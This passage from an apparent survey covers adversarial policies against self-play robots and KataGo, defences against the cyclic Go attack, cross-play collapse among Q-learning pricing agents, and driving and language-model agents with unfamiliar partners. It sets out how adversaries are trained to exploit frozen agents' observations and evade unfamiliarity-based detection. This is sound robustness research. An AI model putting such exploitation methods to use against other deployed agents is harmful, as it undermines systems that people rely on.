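Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took their victims from a public collection of simulated robots. Each robot observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. The robots had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. They play four games:

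- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- In Kick and Defend, a kicker tries to score against a goalkeeper, who has to stay near the goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots meet in a round arena, and a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

The attack begins by freezing the victim's policy. The victim then becomes part of the adversary's environment, as a fixed partner does in Overcooked, so the adversary faces an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning problem. It gets a positive reward at the end of an episode if it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws. It can play against the victim any number of times but has no access to the weights of the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than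 3% of the victim's training. Each adversary's training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker beat the runner in 47% of episodes, while the adversarial blocker beat it in 86% without ever standing up. The adversary fell to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper never stood up either.

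In Sumo Humans, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling robot. Against two other victims, trained from different random seeds, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than the best ordinary opponents did. An agent's vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on its seed, much as image classifiers with different seeds disagree on unfamiliar photographs.

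### Hiding the opponent from the victim

To check that the adversary was winning by influencing what the victim observed, Gleave and colleagues built a masked victim. It has the same network, but its input always shows the opponent in a typical starting position, wherever the opponent really is. The table gives the blocker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass.

| Blocker | Against the ordinary runner | Against the masked runner |
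|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Masking made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker because it could no longer react to the blocker's movements. But against the adversary, masking raised the runner's win rate from 14% to 99%. The adversary could hardly ever stop a runner that did not observe it, so it had been winning through the part of the runner's input that describes the other robot's joints, rather than by physically blocking the runner.

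An ideal reasoner could never do worse by receiving extra information, because it could ignore it. The runner's network, however, had learned to respond to the blocker's position in ways that helped against familiar blockers but made the runner fall when the blocker lay in a particular pose.

### Random and motionless opponents

The adversary's behaviour was also very unlike anything in the victim's training. To test whether unfamiliarity alone caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues used two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo, but as often as 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend. The researchers concluded that most of the victims are robust to unfamiliar observations that nobody has optimised to cause errors.

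The control is more informative in some games than in others. In Sumo, a limp humanoid will probably fall and lose whatever its opponent does. In Kick and Defend, a motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so some of its wins may come from ordinary missed shots. You Shall Not Pass gives the clearest comparison, because the runner still has to stay upright and cross the line. It did so more than 99% of the time against a limp or flailing robot, but only 14% of the time against the adversary.

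The random opponent might still have been less unfamiliar to the network than the adversary was. To measure this, the researchers recorded the activity of the victim's two hidden layers, 128 numbers in all, over 20,000 time steps with each opponent. They then fitted a mixture of 20 bell-shaped distributions to the activity that an ordinary opponent produces:

p(h) = Σ wₖ · N(h; μₖ, Σₖ), summed over k = 1 to 20.

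Here h is the list of 128 numbers, and each component has its own weight wₖ, centre μₖ and spread Σₖ. A low p(h) means the network is in a state it rarely enters against the ordinary opponent. The network's activity was least likely against the adversary, but only slightly more likely against the random opponent, so the two were almost equally unfamiliar by this measure. Yet in You Shall Not Pass the adversary won 86% of episodes and the random opponent won less than 1%.

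Unfamiliarity alone therefore often does little harm, which weakens any account of coordination failure that assumes every new input is likely to cause an error. This also makes harmful inputs harder to detect by their unfamiliarity. A threshold on p(h) strict enough to catch the adversary would probably also flag most of the random opponent's behaviour, which the runner handles without difficulty. In Sumo Humans, even ordinary opponents from other training runs produced activity as unlikely as the random opponent's.

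*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) expresses the difference between unfamiliar and harmful inputs as two attacks on a model that predicts the next move in a game. Write M(b | history) for the probability that the model gives to move b. Both attacks may play only legal moves a:

detour attack: choose the a with the lowest M(a | history)

illegal-move attack: choose the a that maximises M(b | history, a) for some illegal reply b

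The illegal-move attack is designed to cause a particular mistake, while the detour attack only leads the model into unusual games. An unfamiliar partner is more like the detour attack, since its moves may be surprising but are not selected for the errors they cause.

### How much of the input the opponent controls

The adversaries were much less successful in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. An ant's joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, while a humanoid's take 24. Gleave and colleagues regard this as support for their hypothesis that a victim is more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of its input.

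The number of inputs probably explains only part of the difference between humanoids and ants. By the arithmetic of the linear example from image classification, a deliberate attack would have an advantage over random changes of √24 = 4.9 for humanoids and √15 = 3.9 for ants, which is a modest difference. A four-legged robot is also harder to knock off balance than a two-legged one, so small errors in its actions may do less damage. The experiment changed the body and the size of the input together, so it can't separate these effects.

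### Retraining the victim

An obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, training the victim, the runner, this way cut the adversary's win rate from about 87% to around 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

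Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, and also beat the original runner. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it. The defence may therefore have removed much of the original weakness and left an ordinary physical one, which is how Gleave and colleagues interpret the result. They suggest that training against a growing collection of adversaries could work better.

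### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The simulated robots play worse than people do, so their weaknesses might disappear with more skill. Go provides a way to test this. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by self-play, is far stronger than any human when it has time to search.

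KataGo's network estimates how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win. A tree search then explores possible continuations. In the standard form of this search, each step follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where P(a) is the probability that the network gives to move a, Q(a) is the average estimated chance of winning after it, n(a) counts how often the search has tried it, N is the total for the position and c is a constant. Each pass through the tree is called a visit. More visits let the program look further ahead, but the network's own estimates decide where it looks.

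In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and later letting KataGo search more. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Adding a simple rule about when KataGo may pass reduced the adversary's wins to zero in 1,000 games.

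When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the repaired program, they found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as even an amateur would. But it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

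This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% of 50 when KataGo used ten million. The margin of error is wide with so few games (about 58% to 84% for the 72% result), but search on this scale did not solve the problem, and it took over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. The search depends on the network's estimates, so it probably spends few visits on lines that the network wrongly rates as safe.

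The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting a mistake that most human players do not make. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the recorded games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Since a person can reproduce the error at will, against different versions of the program, it affects a wider range of inputs than a tiny region around a single one.

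Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The network's activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Later training on cyclic positions changed the activity in the same channels. This evidence is more specific than the general measure of unfamiliarity from the robot experiments, but it does not explain why KataGo learned to misjudge rings.

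### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of protecting a Go program. They trained new adversaries against each finished defence, because an old adversary's failure shows only that the defence works against that adversary.

KataGo's developers had already introduced the first defence in December 2022. They started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This method is similar to Gessler and colleagues' use of a wider range of starting states in Overcooked.

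For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training the victim to resist it, for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring areas, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

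| Defence | Victim's visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, June 2022 | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 47% | 13% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 65% | 13% |
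| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | "Atari", a new cyclic attack | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | Final-round cyclic | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Final-round cyclic | 42% | 26% |
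| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 78% | 467% |

(The compute for each adversary includes that of any earlier adversary it started from. Wang and colleagues carried out the tests in the first two rows.)

After training on the practice positions, the program no longer lost to the original attack, but a slightly different ring still beat it. For the May 2024 network, adapting an existing adversary took about 293 days on one graphics processor, less than 1% of the computation used to train the victim. The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. An adversary could get it to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from recapturing. This "gift" attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

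Nine rounds of training gave somewhat better protection. The final victim beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, and the "atari" attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the original, undefended KataGo beat the final victim in 66% of games with 4,096 visits on each side. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily see all these rings as versions of the same shape and defend against them in the same way. The networks learned to handle the examples they had practised without learning the general idea, so broader state coverage fixed the situations it included but did not extend reliably to similar ones. This is a reason for caution about the Overcooked result too, since the cooks practised in states that their later test partners had created. The Go test is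 harsher, however, because a retrained adversary searches for whatever the practice positions missed, and an ordinary partner does not.

### What the vision transformer rules out

The cyclic attack works against several Go programs besides KataGo, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. All of them probably use convolutional networks, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this caused the vulnerability. Such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and the method might fail on a large ring of stones.

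The vision transformer lost to the same kind of attack, so the weakness does not require convolution. The transformer was just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. Most of the 467% compute figure in the table comes from training the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took about 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 for training the victim.

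KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, confirmed that the attacks on the transformer and the "atari" attack both still rely on cyclic groups. The shared cause could therefore be self-play, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely candidate, or something more general about deep learning. In self-play, the opponent is an equally strong copy that evaluates positions the same way. It may never build a cyclic group that exposes the error, in which case training would not correct the error in either copy. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the problem.

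### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve since these tests. Its public training run, which began in November 2020, was still producing games in 2026, and its website announced strong new networks in March and April. In May, a new release added experimental support for training transformers (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026). Given Tseng and colleagues' result, switching to transformers would not by itself remove the cyclic weakness.

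The newest KataGo network that they attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to current networks. Higher ratings would not show that current networks are less vulnerable, because the site calculates ratings from games between KataGo networks. A weakness that all the networks share and none exploits would not affect those ratings. Similarly, agents can score highly in Overcooked self-play despite a weakness that appears only with a new partner.

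In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one under conditions that favoured him. He had a two-stone head start in the deciding game and five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026). He began that game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and won by 11.5. The report describes a quiet contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle of the game, and this does not resemble a cyclic attack. Shin had lost the opening game heavily after an unexpected early move by KataGo, according to *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천병혁, 2026).

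The match measured KataGo's strength in ordinary play under a time limit, so it provides little information about the weakness that let Wang and colleagues' expert win after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

### From opponents to partners

Most partners share the team's goal and have no reason to search for another agent's errors. People also rarely seem to find such errors by accident. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of its weaknesses before their attack. So an agent can succeed against thousands of ordinary players and still have a serious error, though the error may matter little until someone looks for it.

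The robots' success against random opponents is limited evidence about cooperation, because the runner can cross the line by itself and a motionless blocker makes its job easier. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, a motionless partner reduces the score to zero, however well the agent handles the unfamiliar sight. The robots had also trained against many older versions of their opponents, whereas the standard Overcooked agents had trained only with copies of themselves. This may be one reason ordinary partners from other training runs caused such large losses in Overcooked, even without a deliberate search for errors.

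Gleave and colleagues avoided cooperative games because a hostile partner can ruin even an optimal agent's score. If one cook blocks the only passage for 400 steps, we learn nothing about the other cook's network. An attack on a cooperative agent should therefore aim for something other than the lowest possible score. One candidate is regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to choose training levels. Here, it would be the gap between the agent's score and the best score achievable with the same partner. If the partner blocks the passage, the best possible score is zero and so is the regret. If the partner leaves plates on the counters and a competent cook could still score 180, an agent that freezes and scores zero has a regret of 180. A search for partners that cause high regret would therefore find those who leave plates out rather than those who block the passage.

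Researchers have already attacked agents in a setting where both sides would prefer to cooperate. Gleave and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Behzadan and Munir, which used an adversarial car to test how well autonomous vehicles avoid collisions. Like the robot on the ground, the attacking car can affect the victim's observations only through its own actions. But a collision, like a low score in the kitchen, may not be the victim's fault, since a car that is trying to crash may hit even an excellent driver.

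Another option is to search for difficult situations instead of hostile partners. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which looks for varied settings in which a multi-agent policy does badly. It works with any type of agent and, unlike the attack on KataGo, does not require training an adversary. Its purpose is similar to that of Gross and colleagues' search for bad starting states, and it could reveal failures that occur without a hostile partner.

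Neither kind of search can by itself distinguish brittleness from incompatible conventions. In the lever game, a partner that always pulls a different lever gives the agent a regret of 1, the largest possible, even though the agent has met no unfamiliar input. Masking part of the agent's input, as was done with the victim, could better separate the two causes. If a cook freezes because its partner is standing somewhere unusual, replacing the partner's position in its input with a familiar one should get it moving again. But two cooks that collide because each relies on the other giving way would still collide if one were hidden from the other.

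## Two comparison cases: pricing agents without a network, driving agents without a gap

Nearly all the agents in the experiments so far used deep networks, so it is hard to tell how much of their trouble with unfamiliar partners comes from the networks. Economists have run a similar experiment with agents that set prices for two competing firms and store what they learn in a table. These agents also lose most of what they achieved together when the partner changes. In self-play driving, by contrast, one study trained deep networks that did as well with partners from other training runs as with partners from their own.

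### Two firms and a table of prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues built the pricing game that most later studies use, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and they set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Firm i sells

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (pᵢ − 1) · qᵢ. In a single round, the price at which neither firm gains by changing is about 1.47, and each firm then earns 0.22. If both charge 1.93, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns 0.34. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.47 while the other stays at 1.93 earns 0.37 and leaves its rival with 0.12. Coordination here means resisting that temptation and keeping prices high. Economists call it collusion, and buyers pay for it, so they benefit when it collapses.

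Each firm's agent chooses from 15 prices and observes only the two prices of the previous round. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries, each an estimate of the long-run profit from charging price p in state s. After each round the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ × highest Q in the next state],

with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. This is the Q-learning of the Button Game with a term added for future profits. The agents choose at random at first and less and less often as training goes on. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, they closed 85% of the distance between the competitive profit and the monopoly profit without exchanging any messages.

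*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The pricing game is more useful here as a control than as a model of real firms, because it pairs unfamiliar agents from separate training runs but involves no neural network.

### Changing the rival

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs for two million rounds each. They then switched off all learning and random choice, and put agents from different pairs together in 2,000 random matches, averaging over all 225 starting states. Their measure is

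collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473),

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index was 0.669 for agents that had trained together and 0.134 for strangers, a fall of 80%. In terms of prices, buyers would pay about 1.53 instead of 1.78. A large gap between self-play and cross-play therefore does not require a deep network.

The index fell to 0.138 even when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so their failure was not simply a disagreement about what to charge. Two such agents would presumably hold that price if they started there, but from most other states they never reached it.

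Earlier rematches gave similar results. Calvano and colleagues left learning on and switched off only the random choices. Profits fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, then recovered to slightly below their earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) froze the agents in a version with 20 prices and found that agents that had not trained together returned, on average, to the competitive outcome. When they paired agents with rivals whose costs differed from the training rival's, the index fell by 72% on the proportional measure used for joint policy correlation.

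### Untested entries or a private way back

A table contains a value for every state from the start, including states the agent hardly visits. Calvano and colleagues set each starting value to the long-run profit against a rival that picks prices at random. As a pair stops choosing prices at random, it settles into a few states, often just one, and the rest of the table stops changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso regard those entries as effectively untrained and describe the collapse as an out-of-distribution failure. They also call collusion a convention that the pair keeps, so they endorse both explanations.

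The entries probably hold outdated values rather than their starting ones. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, random choices alone updated each entry about 20 times, which reduced the weight of its starting value to 3%. But most of those updates came early, because after 500,000 rounds an agent chose at random only 14% of the time. Many of the rarely visited entries therefore record profits against a rival that was still choosing largely at random.

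The demand formula lets us roughly estimate the effect of blank entries. Against a rival that picks prices at random, the most profitable of the 15 prices is about 1.58. Two untrained agents with Calvano and colleagues' starting values would both charge that price in every state, much like a network that falls back on a constant guess, and their index would be about 0.24. The strangers' index was lower, at 0.134. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the same starting values, blank entries cannot explain the whole collapse, and the agents must have learned responses that push prices down when they face a stranger.

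Their experiment with finer price grids supports this estimate. With 200 prices, the table has 200³ = 8 million entries, and two million rounds can change at most a quarter of them. Pairs that trained together on this grid had an average index of 0.23, close to what blank tables would give, with almost no variation between pairs.

With only 225 states, a pair's behaviour can be checked in every one. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 states. After a forced price change, trained pairs took about five rounds to return. A stranger therefore cannot put an agent from one of these 914 pairs in a state from which it would have failed to recover with its own partner. The stranger does change the reply to each price, just as a new cook in the narrow passage changes the result of a familiar move. This favours incompatible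 conventions as the explanation for failures with strangers. However, returning is weak evidence that each table entry is sensible, because pairs of randomly filled tables also returned 70% of the time, in about 14 rounds.

Better preparation would still have helped with some partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each agent with a scripted rival that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. An agent could have kept earning high profits by not cutting its price, but 77% of the agents undercut the rival within four rounds. They also found that a forced price rise provoked the same price war as a price cut. This casts doubt on Calvano and colleagues' interpretation of the price war as a learned punishment, which an agent ought to be able to use against any rival. The best strategy against an agent's own training partner would have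 earned 17.5% more on average than the agent did. High prices seem to have lasted because neither agent tried the strategies that would have earned more.

### What a network would add

As in the Button Game, a network might do better or worse than a table because it spreads each update to similar inputs. Calvano and colleagues suggest this could speed up learning, since neighbouring prices have similar effects. An agent that has learned a good reply to a price of 1.78 might then reply well to 1.82 without having encountered it. But a network can also spread a bad reply this way, and training around the final price can overwrite what it learned about other prices.

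*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) mentions a simulation in which deep Q-learning gave results similar to Calvano and colleagues'. That comparison concerns the prices agents reach and does not settle whether a network would make the fall larger or smaller when agents meet unfamiliar partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claims to agents that learn with tables, but note that anyone could run the same rematch with deep networks.

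Eschenbaum and colleagues found a change that made the agents' prices survive a new rival. They let each agent see only its own last price. A frozen agent of this kind follows a rule of the form

next price = g(own last price),

so it produces the same sequence of prices whoever the rival is. Hiding the opponent protected the simulated runner in the same way. In the pricing game, the index with strangers was almost identical to the index in training. However, it was high only in the settings with higher costs, and an agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond to being undercut. Eschenbaum and colleagues warn that firms could make collusion robust by agreeing on the general design of their agents, without ever discussing prices. Treutlein and colleagues proposed the same kind of agreement for designers who want their agents to cooperate.

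### Drivers that work with other training runs

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, started with a network that imitated recorded human driving in one city. To adapt it to another, they generated 25,600 traffic scenes from the second city's map and trained the network there by self-play, with copies of it driving all the cars. Each driver received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. In the move from Boston to Singapore, the original network reached its goal in 42% of test scenes, and the adapted drivers did so in about 90%.

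The team then repeated the self-play stage with five random seeds and tested all 25 pairings at several points in training. The table gives the range of success rates across those points.

| Move | Stages tested | Own partner | Partner from another run | Largest difference at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 19 | 87.3–94.3% | 87.2–94.3% | 0.3 points |
| Singapore to Boston | 17 | 72.4–88.5% | 72.1–88.2% | 0.5 points |
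| Singapore to Pittsburgh | 12 | 79.6–86.2% | 79.3–85.8% | 0.5 points |

Deep networks trained by self-play can therefore work with partners from other runs almost as well as with partners from their own run. But drivers this similar may create few unfamiliar situations for one another, so the result does not show that the networks handle unfamiliar inputs well.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues credit the shared imitator. All five drivers began as the same network, and training penalised them for moving away from it. For each observation, the penalty is proportional to

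D = Σ π⁰(a) log [π⁰(a) / π(a)], summed over the actions a,

where π⁰ is the imitator and π the driver in training. Suppose the imitator is equally likely to wait or go at a junction. A driver that goes 80% of the time has a D of 0.22, while one that goes 99% of the time has a D of 1.61. The penalty thus discourages a run from turning an arbitrary preference into a fixed habit. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a human-like reference model for a related reason, arguing that drivers trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

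These five drivers are less independent of one another than most of the unfamiliar partners in earlier experiments. In Yokai, Wolski and colleagues varied even the type of network, so their agents could not all have been derived from a single trained one. Running the same cross-play on drivers trained without the imitator would test the penalty directly. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained such drivers, which reached their goals in about 99% of scenes with their own partners but moved less like people. However, they ran cross-play only on the drivers trained with the penalty.

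The map also fixes some conventions in advance. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston. In one Boston scene, the imitator trained in Singapore kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on. The map data specify the direction of each lane, so the same information favors keeping right in every self-play run in Boston. The lever game has no such information to favor the same one of the nine levers in separate runs.

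Another possible reason is that the task requires little coordination. After the move to Singapore, the adapted drivers failed in 7.7% of scenes, but failures involving a collision with another car occurred in only 0.7%. In most of the other failures, the driver ran out of time. Even the unadapted imitator, which failed in 57.7% of scenes, had collisions in only 3.9%. If success depends mostly on staying on the road and arriving on time, a new partner would hardly change the success rate, as in the apple-collecting game where Lanctot and colleagues found almost no loss. However, some of the timeouts may have been stand-offs between cars.

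Practice in 25,600 scenes probably also helped, as varied kitchens did in Overcooked. The experiment did not vary the number of scenes while keeping everything else fixed, so it gives no estimate of how much this helped.

The drivers succeeded somewhat less often when the other cars replayed recorded human journeys. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to the loss of conventions, such as expecting another driver to make room at a merge. But a replayed car cannot react to other cars, which would probably lower any driver's success rate.

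### Drivers of a different kind

A harder test puts a self-play driver among cars that follow different rules. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) ran this test in 1,000 busy traffic scenes. The tested driver scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, it scores up to 100 for smooth, well-aligned driving.

| Driver tested | Among self-play drivers | Among rule-based drivers | Among cautious self-play drivers | Among replayed human drivers |
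|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play network | 59.5 | 46.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Network that imitates people | 33.3 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| Simple car-following rule | 20.5 | 15.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 |

(The self-play drivers in the first column of scores are copies of the self-play network in the first row. The rule-based drivers follow the simple rule in the last row.)

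Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play network had overfitted to its training partners. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because rule-based traffic is evidently harder for all four drivers. The self-play network scored 22% lower in rule-based traffic than in self-play traffic, but the other three drivers, none of which had trained by self-play, also scored between 17% and 27% lower. Even the simple rule did worse in rule-based traffic.

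The collision figures are more convincing. The self-play network caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself and about ten times as many among rule-based cars. This difference persisted through 100 billion steps of self-play training. Adding comfort and lane keeping to the reward made it larger.

The researchers trained another network by self-play with a different reward, and could make it drive aggressively or cautiously. Compared with driving among copies of itself, the first network scored only about a point less among the aggressive drivers (58.4), but 15 points less among the cautious ones. The partner's driving style seems to have mattered more than whether the two had trained together. This helps reconcile the study with Wang, Rahmani and colleagues' results, since their five drivers all learned the same style from the same imitator.

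Gigaflow, a self-play system from 2025, handled rule-based traffic much better. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to its varied rewards. Each simulated driver received its own weights for goals such as avoiding collisions, so a single network learned to drive in many styles and encountered all of them in traffic during training. *TerraZero* (2026) attributes its system's robustness to self-play combined with random variation in the simulation.

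Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks about a tenth of the size. On three sets of test routes in another simulator, among unfamiliar rule-based cars, Gigaflow had scored 92 to 99 out of 100, while their better-driving network scored 17 to 29. Collisions with other cars explained little of this difference, since they were about as rare as Gigaflow's. The network lost many points for running red lights and stop signs, partly because the test applied rules that were not applied in training.

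During training, Sisask and colleagues randomly varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the network this information. Networks trained without this variation steered too much or too little in the new simulator, so they made no meaningful progress. This failure clearly shows brittleness without any partner involved.

The network got stuck in 17% of the test scenarios, in two kinds of situation. Sometimes it stopped in the middle of a tight turn although there was room to continue, which the researchers attribute to the turns being unlike those on the Tartu map. At other times it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both cars braked and neither backed off. Training on more maps might fix the tight turns, but the stand-off depends on what the other driver does next. Sisask and colleagues list relying too heavily on other cars' cooperation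 among the causes of the network's poor results.

Self-play can also produce driving habits that differ from human ones. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which two cars, both driven by the network, would collide at a junction unless one slowed down. One came from a main road, the other from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the line from the network changed who gave way in only one scene. The two copies had some other way of deciding who went first, which a human driver who expects priority on the main road would not know.

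## Language-model agents with unfamiliar partners

Most of the agents in the earlier experiments had learned only one task and had few ways to communicate with a partner. A large language model, by contrast, has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, including descriptions of many human conventions. An agent built on one can send a partner messages in ordinary language, and it can adapt during a conversation because each new message becomes part of its input.

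Being able to talk should remove some coordination problems. In the lever game, a player who could point out a lever in advance would raise the score with a stranger from 0.11 to 1. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue more generally that if agents want the same outcome, one can announce its action and the others can follow, since nobody gains by lying. But the agents first have to notice that they need to agree on something, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. They also have to connect words to actions in the same way. For example, "the fourth lever from the left" refers to different levers for players standing on opposite sides of them.

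### Two countries' rules for an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues tested a case in which drivers cannot declare a convention. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, by training each one further on a narrow set of examples. One copy learned US driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. The other learned Indian rules, which the researchers took to require pulling over to the left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached the two drivers from behind on a two-lane road. Another model described the scene in words, and each driver replied with an action such as moving to the right lane. The pair failed if their moves blocked the ambulance.

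Two unspecialised copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40 simulations, while the two specialised models failed in 31 of 40. The 95% confidence intervals for these failure rates are roughly 1% to 17% and 62% to 88%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The obvious explanation is that the models learned conflicting conventions. If one car moves right and the other left, they block both lanes, even though each driver has done what it learned to do in a situation its training covered. Hammond and colleagues report that the specialised models often chose opposite sides.

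However, the comparison changed two things at once. The specialised models followed different rules from each other and, unlike the unspecialised pair, had been fine-tuned. They were fine-tuned on questions and answers about traffic rules but tested on descriptions of scenes. This narrow training may have made them worse at handling the test descriptions.

The experiment lacks a control that pairs two models fine-tuned separately on the same country's rules. If two models trained on US rules almost always cleared the road, the conflict between different countries' rules would explain the failures. If they also blocked the ambulance in most scenes, fine-tuning would have made them brittle. Recording what each model does alone would also help, because a brittle model might keep going, while one with a clear convention should reliably pull over to the side its rules require.

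Even with this control, the experiment could not show how often separately developed models clash, because the researchers deliberately gave these two models opposite rules. Telling both models which country they were in might have prevented many of the failures, much as the map showed the self-play drivers which side of the road to use.

### Two halves of a maze

In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to find a route through a 6 × 6 maze. Each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could exchange up to 50 messages in any format. Another language model extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checked it against the maze.

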